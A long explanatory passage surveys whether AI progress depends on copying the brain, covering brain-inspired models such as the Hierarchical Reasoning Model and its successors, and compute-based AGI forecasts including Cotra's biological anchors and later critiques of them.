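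The body would also have to match the speed of the brain model. An emulation running at a tenth of normal speed could not catch a real ball with a robot hand, so it would need a virtual world that ran equally slowly. If a model of an infant's brain ran ten times faster than normal, its builders could speed up a virtual nursery to match, but human parents would respond ten times too slowly. The builders would have to run the model at normal speed or find artificial teachers to talk to it. A language model good enough for that job would already have much of the intelligence they were trying to create.

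## Borrowing principles from the brain instead of copying it

Engineers who take only general principles from the brain don't have to give their system a virtual body or an environment to grow up in. But they have to guess which of the brain's features make it intelligent, and then show that their system works because of those features. Several of AI's basic ideas came from neuroscience long ago. The evidence that useful ideas still come from it is weaker, because many systems that their builders call brain-like turn out to work mainly for other reasons.

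### What AI took from neuroscience

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that turns on when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned by adjusting the strength of each input. The units in today's neural networks still work in much the same way and leave out most of what biologists have since learned about neurons.

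The design of convolutional networks draws more on the brain's wiring. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron, a network that alternates layers that detect features with layers that tolerate small shifts. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

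Ideas about learning from reward have passed in both directions between AI and the study of animals and their brains. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to how much an outcome surprises them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into algorithms in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later recognised the algorithms' error signal in recordings of dopamine neurons. Deep learning has also changed how some neuroscientists think about the cortex. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that it prompted his 2016 proposal about the brain's internal goals.

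Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text. Earlier language networks read one word after another, which left most of a chip's circuits idle during training. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. It gives each word a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The better one word's query matches another word's key, the more information passes from the second word to the first. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", the query for "it" should match the key for "ball". This requires an exact record of every earlier word, and no known brain circuit keeps one. James Whittington and colleagues showed in 2022 that a modified transformer resembles a model of the hippocampus, but the transformer's inventors had not used the hippocampus to design it.

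The May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks, multi-layer networks, modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning step by step before answering. Only neural networks came directly from neuroscience, though training on human feedback uses reward learning, which draws partly on animal psychology. Researchers might have invented even neural networks without studying the brain, since statisticians were already fitting weighted sums to data. Imitating the brain contributed a good deal to AI's starting point but much less to its progress since 2012.

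### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known recent attempt to improve AI by imitating the brain comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from three observations about the cortex: its higher areas combine information over longer periods than its lower ones, the levels run at different speeds, and feedback between them lets the brain refine a first impression. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders believe their design can surpass transformers entirely, although each of its two modules is a small transformer.

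The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module for detailed work and a slow one for planning. Each keeps a state, which is a large set of numbers:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), after every second step

In the published experiments, the model runs two fast updates and one slow update, repeats that sequence once, and reads its answer from the slow state. Each of these six updates passes through four layers. An outer loop repeats the whole process up to 16 times, starting each time from the states the previous round produced. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights. A puzzle can therefore pass through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

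The researchers tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM, which had 27 million weights and had trained on about 1,000 puzzles, solved 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, solved 34.5%.

### Which parts of HRM mattered

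ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, checked the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of the puzzles the foundation had kept private, which is impressive for such a small model, but only 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned it and it did less computation. The outer loop made far more difference. Allowing one extra round raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training, since a model trained with 16 rounds scored more than 15 points higher on its first answer than one trained with a single round.

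HRM also solves puzzles differently from a person, who can look at a new puzzle's examples and find the rule. HRM receives a grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and it has to learn what each label means from that puzzle's examples during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen. When the foundation removed all the training puzzles except those in the test, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's success came from fitting the puzzles it would be tested on. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 449 million numbers in the table of labels, about 16 times as many as in the network.

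In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological reasoning altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for everything. She treats HRM's slow state as a draft of the answer and its fast state as working notes. The network revises the notes six times and then the draft once. With 7 million weights, TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that *Less is More* won the competition's first prize for a paper.

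In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on hard sudoku puzzles, the improvement came mostly from sending errors back through more passes. HRM sends them back through only the last two of its six passes. Its designers defended this shortcut partly on biological grounds, because a brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity and run through it in reverse. TRM sends errors back through a complete cycle of seven passes and solved 87.4% of the sudokus, against 55.0% for HRM. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used HRM's shortcut in TRM, its score dropped to 56.5%. On this task, one of the more brain-like parts of HRM probably hurt its performance the most.

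Her reading of the two states also suggests a more ordinary explanation for a resemblance that Wang and colleagues found between HRM and the mouse cortex. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied along while HRM solved sudokus. They found about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3.0. The ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM didn't show this difference between modules, so training had produced it. But if the slow state holds the draft answer, it has to differ from one sudoku to the next, which could make its activity more varied whether or not the cortex works the same way. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

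TRM depends on labels in the same way HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solves nothing when given the wrong label, and that about 11 points of its score come from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and voting on the answer.

### Does working at several speeds help?

Later models have stripped away more of HRM's design, and their scores have mostly gone up.

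| Model | What remains of the two-speed design | Weights in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two networks, two speeds | 27 million | 40.3% | 5% |
| TRM | One network, two states, two speeds | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' model | One state, many speeds | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | One state, one speed | 14 million | 53.8% | 16.0% |

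The last row comes from *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which applies a plain transformer repeatedly and attributes most of HRM's gains to repetition rather than hierarchy. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other models, because this one has twice as many layers as the two above it and trained for twice as long as the one directly above.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) tests the speeds more fairly. Its model has a single state of 512 channels. At each step, the fastest channel takes on a completely new value, while the slowest moves only 1/49 of the way towards one. Its answer comes from the slower half of the channels. The model solved 91.2% of the hard sudokus, compared with 55.0% when every channel ran at the fastest speed and 81.9% when they all shared one intermediate speed. Using a spread of speeds therefore added about nine percentage points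 over the single intermediate speed, which gives some support to one of the three principles behind HRM. Glass and colleagues think the spread helps by keeping the network from memorising its training puzzles. Engineers have used networks with several speeds for decades.

More levels may not help further. Neri and colleagues added an intermediate speed to HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model and saw no consistent benefit. But they had the resources for so little training that hardly any version solved a puzzle, so their experiment doesn't settle whether an extra level helps.

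Sapient has since applied its design to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which is close to the scores of some models that used at least about a hundred times as much computation. The team made two changes besides the brain-inspired design. They trained the model only on questions with answers, and it had to predict only the answers. They also let it process each word of a question using the words both before and after it, whereas most language models use only the words before.

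| Training method | Transformer | HRM-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict answers only | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Predict answers only, read questions in both directions | 53.2% | 60.7% |

All six MMLU scores come from models that used about the same amount of computation. The new training method raised the transformer's score by nearly 13 points, and HRM's design added another 7.5. A larger transformer with the same computing budget reached 56.7%, which reduces the design's advantage to four points. This is still the best evidence that HRM's structure is useful, and it comes from a much broader test than sudoku. At this size, TRM's single shared network was unstable during training, so separate modules may matter more in large models than in small ones. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage lasts at the scale of the leading language models.

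### Columns and spikes

The Thousand Brains Project takes more from neuroscience than HRM does. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, based it on Mountcastle's idea that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. He proposes that each small column of cortex learns complete models of objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves, and that the columns vote on what they are sensing. In 2025, Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty, the project's first working system, on a standard set of household objects. Monty moves a small sensor over an object, stores what it finds at each location, and recognises the object and its orientation from new angles. It learned new objects quickly without forgetting old ones, and it used far less computation than the deep networks the team compared it with.

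Monty stores a separate model for each object, so learning about a mug can't overwrite its model of a spoon. An ordinary database has the same advantage, so this doesn't show that a design based on cortical columns is responsible. The team did test voting, and found that recognition was faster when several modules shared their guesses. But Monty has only been shown to work on objects, and Hawkins's theory is that the same circuit also handles language and abstract thought.

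SpikingBrain, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, borrows the idea of spikes from the brain. Its larger version has 76 billion weights. The researchers started from Qwen, an ordinary transformer, replaced much of its attention with a kind that needs less computation, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. They also converted the signals between units into counts of spikes, about 69% of which were zero. The models performed about as well as some ordinary open models, and the smaller one began answering extremely long prompts more than 100 times faster.

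The speed came from the more efficient attention, which doesn't need spikes. Spikes could save energy on chips that skip the zeros, but the models ran on conventional GPUs. The model also inherited most of its knowledge from a transformer, so it is weak evidence that a spiking network could have learned the same things by itself.

### The argument from flight

People often answer calls for more brain-like AI by pointing out that aircraft don't flap their wings. Daniel Kokotajlo builds an argument on this comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines a sceptic in the 1890s who lists everything engineers don't understand about birds, such as how they soar without flapping and steer without crashing. The list would have been accurate but almost useless for predicting when people would fly.

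Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal more chances to die before it could reproduce. Evolution would therefore have favored brains full of clever shortcuts. Engineers who can use a bigger network and more training may not need them, so the brain would look just as intricate even if there were an easy way to build AI.

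Kokotajlo also thinks that brute force makes a working design easier to find. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, even a crude craft with a rotor at each end could fly. He grants that some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would have failed with any engine. His assistant collected figures on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments explain why they were the first to fly, but not why flight came in that decade.

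Anyone who says AI must copy some feature of the brain therefore has to show that AI needs the feature and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough computing power. So far, AI has not needed the brain's learning rule, because backpropagation works in its place.

Kokotajlo himself calls the analogy weak evidence, since it is a single case. Another weakness is that power was not the only obstacle to flight. Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered aircraft lifted off its track in 1894, but he couldn't control it. The Wrights solved that problem by twisting the wings, an idea they took partly from watching birds. Their early gliders also relied on Otto Lilienthal's measurements of curved, birdlike wings. The Wrights borrowed a few principles from birds and tested them, as the designers of convolutional networks did with the visual cortex.

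A bigger difference is that everyone can see whether a machine flies, but intelligence is harder to judge. It is a collection of abilities, and a system can be far better than people at some and hopeless at others. Aircraft still can't land on a twig, heal a damaged wing or live on seeds, but passengers don't need them to. If AI has to match every human ability, engineers may need to use more of the brain's design than if it only has to do valuable work.

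### A method nobody has found

Byrnes thinks the important principle is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. If one of these theories were complete and correct, he says, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, but so far the theories have produced only toy programs.

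His view leads him to predict that language models will never manage projects like founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects the new method to do such things and to need only about one gaming GPU, even for training. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it will be at most about 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. He guesses that all this is probably 5 to 25 years off.

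The prediction about hardware is hard to reconcile with simple counts of the brain's parts. At one byte per synaptic weight, a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 1/4,000 of the brain's weights. Byrnes answers that the brain may use many synapses and cells for what a chip could do with one stored number. This may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing the brain's algorithm.

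Byrnes answers the most obvious objection, that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed, by arguing that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted everyone despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, researchers proved it with AI. The example still shows that a solution can stay hidden for a long time, since the problem had been open since 1859. But Byrnes also expected language models to be no more important in finding the new method than earlier research tools, such as search engines, and that now looks doubtful. If AI can help settle problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, it may well help find a better learning algorithm, and people may never need to work out how the cortex learns.

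Even simple ideas can take a long time to develop. The main ideas behind the transformer fit in a short paper, but thousands of people worked for years to get from there to today's models. Still, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the fair point that AI may not be far off even if it needs a new idea, because the last few landmarks came only two to seven years apart. That idea may also come from outside neuroscience. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that oversized networks could learn more like humans if engineers trained them with much larger steps and stronger limits on their weights.

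### What AI can do without copying the brain

The small recursive models in the table above solved between 5% and 16% of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It also scores 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules. With a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scores 100%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1%.

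Models can also carry out long projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. The leading language models grew out of the transformer, and their makers got these results mainly by adding computing power and data and improving training. This is roughly what you would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because a person still supervised the work and nobody has reported an AI building a large company alone.

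Researchers most often name continual learning as the human ability AI still lacks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Most language models can't do this because their weights stay fixed once people start using them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers consider this a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest, and compares the missing part to the hippocampus. Researchers also often say that AI lacks the human abilities to learn from little data and to handle physical objects.

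Engineers may be able to work around the problem. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that longer prompts, saved notes and good search tools could be enough, just as fixed wings and strong engines were enough for flight. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that a model can consult only a limited amount of text at once and may fail to find the right note.

To help settle this, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, giving it the best textbooks on the subject, and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail however many notes it wrote, because each idea builds on others and it would have to make sense of them all again for every word it produced. A student's brain changes as she studies, so she already understands the earlier chapters when she reaches the later ones. His critics reply that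 a model could learn to write explanations it could quickly use later. Nobody has run the experiment. Even if the model failed, engineers could let it update its weights as it studied, perhaps with backpropagation.

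## From compute estimates to dates

Many forecasters have used hardware trends to try to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Computers have become faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, while nobody can forecast when someone will discover a missing principle of intelligence. The forecasters estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, then extend the trend in computer speed to find the year when computers would match it.

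### Bostrom's dates

In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. To reach Moravec's figure of 10^14, speed had to double about six times:

10^14 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 67 ≈ 2^6

Reaching 10^17 would take about sixteen doublings. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take 12 to 18 months, so he expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had machines that fast.

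Errors in the brain estimate don't change such a forecast much, which is a large part of its appeal. If the brain needs ten times as many operations as the forecaster thought, hardware has to double another 3.3 times, which takes only three to five years.

Both predicted hardware dates proved correct. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, running the standard benchmark at about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

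He guessed that by about 2012, researchers would know the brain's basic principles well enough to program them into a computer, but they still don't know how the cortex learns. AI did leap forward in 2012, but because of AlexNet and backpropagation, not a new discovery about the brain.

Bostrom wrote that he would outline "the case for" expecting superintelligence within the first third of this century. In a note from March 2008, he explained that he hadn't meant to deny there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. So he was forecasting when the hardware would exist, and never claimed that AI would probably arrive with it.

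### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Japan's Earth Simulator was already four times that fast by 2004, but there was no human-level AI in 2010. By then Moravec had moved his forecast back. In 1998 he raised his brain estimate to 10^14 operations per second and said that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

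In 2001, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. A graphics card that cost a little under $1,000 in 2023 performed about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic, about 1/500 of his estimate. The card is faster in lower-precision arithmetic but still falls short.

Yet Kurzweil's forecast for AI itself may still prove right. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in the late 2020s. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. If their forecasts are right, it won't be because hardware became as cheap as Kurzweil expected. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers, so the power of a $1,000 machine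 hardly matters to them.

### From running a brain to training one

The early forecasts compared computers with the speed of a working brain and left out the cost of teaching it. Suppose an engineer in 2005 had known the cortex's learning rules and starting structure. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Someone takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn into an adult at the peak of their career. The learning therefore takes

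10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Raising one artificial adult on Blue Gene/L would have taken 3.8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 120 years. Even with Moravec's lower figure of 10^14, it would have taken 12 years, and the engineer would almost certainly have had to try more than once.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on training instead. She tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly chips would become cheaper, and how much someone would pay for a single training run.

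A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to guess the training compute. Cotra used several because she did not know which comparison was right.

### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor is the computation a human brain performs by age 32, estimated at 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is as uncertain as the brain's speed. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

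Cotra thought engineers would need about a thousand times more computation than a brain, or 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people. By her estimate, the language model GPT-3 had read as much text as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with evolved abilities that a machine might need extra computation to acquire.

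She then adjusted the estimate because nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost only about $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a little more computation had been enough, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out the lowest values and reduced the probability of those just above them, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

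This market argument is reasonable, but it assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity. In 2020, few of them believed that simply making language models larger would produce useful systems.

### The neural-network anchors

Cotra put most weight on three anchors that start from the brain's computing speed but use experience with artificial neural networks to estimate how much compute training takes. The calculation has four steps.

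She began with a network that performs 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs were probably less efficient than evolution's. She then estimated its number of adjustable weights. In existing networks, each weight is used in roughly 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs, and a system at human speed might run 0.1 to 10 times per second. She settled on about 30 operations per weight per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 weights, within the usual range for the number of synapses in a brain.

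Larger networks need more examples to learn from. Extending the trend for language models gives about 10^13 examples for a network of this size, according to a summary by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

The last step concerns how long each example lasts. Cotra calls this the effective horizon, and it is roughly how much experience the system needs before it gets useful feedback. A network that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right. One that learns to run a company might have to wait years. The total is then

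training compute = 10^16 FLOP/s × seconds per example × 10^13 examples.

This comes to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds, 3 × 10^33 for about nine hours, and 3 × 10^36 for a year. Her published medians are 3 to 30 times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values instead of single numbers.

The horizon therefore changes the answer by a factor of about a million, far more than most disagreements about how neurons work. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought systems with short horizons could do a lot of valuable work, such as customer service and routine programming, but transformative AI might have to learn complicated new skills over months, as people do. Training would take far less compute if a system could learn most of that ability from shorter tasks than if it had to practise only on months-long examples, which would take an enormous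 amount.

### Genomes and evolution

Two more anchors treat the human brain as the product of a long search by evolution. For the first, Cotra used the formula above but replaced the 3 × 10^14 weights with 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte of the human genome. She assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, similar to a human generation. She doubted that engineers could soon design anything so compact, because each weight would have to control millions of operations.

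The other anchor is the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Cotra took this period as 10^16 seconds. She assumed that for most of it, the typical ancestor was about as complex as a small worm, with 10^21 such creatures alive at a time and each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

All these inputs are very rough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the figure and proposes an alternative based on thermodynamics. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough. She reasoned that evolution used computation very wastefully, since it depended on noisy signals of success and populations much larger than necessary.

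| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

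To turn these figures into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years until it reached a limit of around 1% of a large country's GDP. Her median date was 2052. In his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that she also found a 10% chance by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

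### How today's training runs compare

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of the unadjusted lifetime figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime figure, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* makes a similar comparison, putting 30 years of human learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. It notes that networks trained with that much computation already have many human abilities, and predicts that AGI will need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4. It attributes the remaining gap partly to memory. A brain reads its synapses about as often as it computes with them, whereas a GPU can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

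Broadly capable systems appeared within a few orders of magnitude of 10^24 FLOP rather than near 10^38. This is some evidence that the low anchors were more relevant than Cotra believed. But language models learned from what people had already written, so the computation in one lifetime may not be a fair comparison.

### Whether the brain is a useful yardstick

Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that all such forecasts fail for the same reason. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing power, but they have no graph of the other two.

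Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computing power seriously only because they know so little about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

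He is also confident that someone with enough knowledge could build a mind that uses less computation than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times per second, so anything people do in a fraction of a second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row, though the brain does vast numbers of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row each second, which lets it do some tasks with much less computation.

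One answer to Yudkowsky is that a brain estimate can still be useful as a rough upper limit. If blind evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, competent engineers with the same amount should manage it eventually, perhaps with one or two orders of magnitude to spare. Supporters of Cotra's forecast defended it as an attempt to bound the date, not pinpoint it. But we can't tell from such a bound how long the engineers would take. Moravec's figure was a reasonable estimate of the brain's speed, and computers passed it long before anyone knew how to use that much power.

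The energy comparison also proves less than Yudkowsky thinks. AI improves regularly with more training compute, but nobody has found a similar pattern for using more electricity on the same chip. Computation is therefore at least the right kind of quantity to forecast with, though this doesn't show that the amount the brain uses is the right target.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), made a more specific objection to the factor of ten between the brain's speed and the network's. Cotra based that factor partly on Christiano's comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts. Some of these compared dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, and Schneider-Joseph argued that they have little to do with how good learning algorithms were in 2020. Someone who made the same comparisons twenty years earlier or later would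 have found nearly the same gap, even though algorithms had improved enormously in between.

Shah had noticed a related problem in 2020. The brain's speed doesn't change, so anyone who assumed that a machine needed the same speed would have reached the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, ignoring 40 years of progress in algorithms. He thought comparing human inventions with nature would solve this, because older inventions would have compared less well. Schneider-Joseph's examples suggest that older inventions mostly wouldn't have compared less well.

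Cotra also compared networks with animals that have similar computing power. AlphaStar, for instance, seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. That comparison would change as algorithms improved, so it partly answers the objection, but judging whether a video-game program is as clever as a bee takes a lot of guesswork. Any error in the network's estimated computing power is also roughly squared in the training estimate, because a larger network needs both more computing power to run and more examples. If the network needs a tenth of the computing power she assumed, training needs about a hundredth.

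### Why 2052 now looks late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to the forecast and asked why its date now seemed about twenty years too late. He used a 2025 analysis by John Crox that compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

The main error was in effective compute, which is the computation used in the largest training run multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by about 10.7. Raw computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected them to improve by only about 30%. Over six years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

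Her estimate for algorithms rested mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that by 2019, engineers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than in 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it as easily. Later work found much faster improvement on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without her adjustment, the study's rate is an efficiency gain of only about 1.7 times a year.

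The blogger Nostalgebraist had partly anticipated this. According to Alexander, he argued that the elaborate forecast was mostly an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful and cheaper chips, would continue. He also pointed out that Cotra admitted spending the least time on algorithms. Alexander replies that every forecast takes some trends for granted, and that Cotra still used them to calculate something new. Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated forecast could depend on one or two numbers nobody had examined closely, although chip prices turned out not to be the main problem.

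The corrected growth rate makes it possible to see roughly where AI stands on Cotra's scale. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of mid-2026 were worth about

(3 × 10^23) × 10.7^6 ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

That is about a twentieth of the short-horizon median, which the trend would pass in late 2027. It would pass the medium-horizon median in about 2031 and the long-horizon one in about 2034. These dates assume that growth continues, but companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. The same trend passed the adjusted lifetime median of 10^28 in late 2024, without anything like a second industrial revolution. This counts against that anchor, but not decisively, because Cotra had allowed for a long tail of higher values.

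At this rate, a tenfold error in the anchor moves the date by only about a year. Alexander similarly points out that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the middle anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Crox put the newer figures into a later model, by Tom Davidson, and got 2030. Davidson's model also includes AI that speeds up AI research, so the result isn't simply a corrected version of Cotra's.

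Alexander concludes that the method worked well except for one bad number. A rebuttal on LessWrong argues that this is too generous. Averaging several guesses helps only if there is good reason to think that some of them are near the truth, and the rebuttal argues that the worm calculation suggests the process for choosing them was not grounded in reality. Implausible guesses don't make a forecast trustworthy just because their errors happen to cancel out.

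The rebuttal also disputed Alexander's claim that progress had come from steadily increasing training compute. GPT-5 probably took only two or three times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Yudkowsky had warned that some new method would upset the forecast, and this could be one. Alexander thinks the change is too small to explain a twenty-year error.

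Training compute has been a much better guide to progress in AI than Yudkowsky expected, but the biological part of the forecast contributed little to that success. Someone who had extended the same trends without a brain estimate would also have predicted rapid improvement. The anchors were meant to estimate the point at which the trend would reach transformative AI, and nobody can judge how accurate they were until that happens.

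Cotra also understated the uncertainty. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with pointing out that she used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, where she should have used ranges. As a result, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now near the middle of many people's forecasts.

### Dates for copying a brain

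Forecast dates for whole brain emulation have mostly been later than those for AI, although enthusiasts have sometimes been very optimistic. In 2009, Henry Markram, founder of the Blue Brain Project, said that his team could build a model of the human brain within ten years, but it had not done so by 2019.

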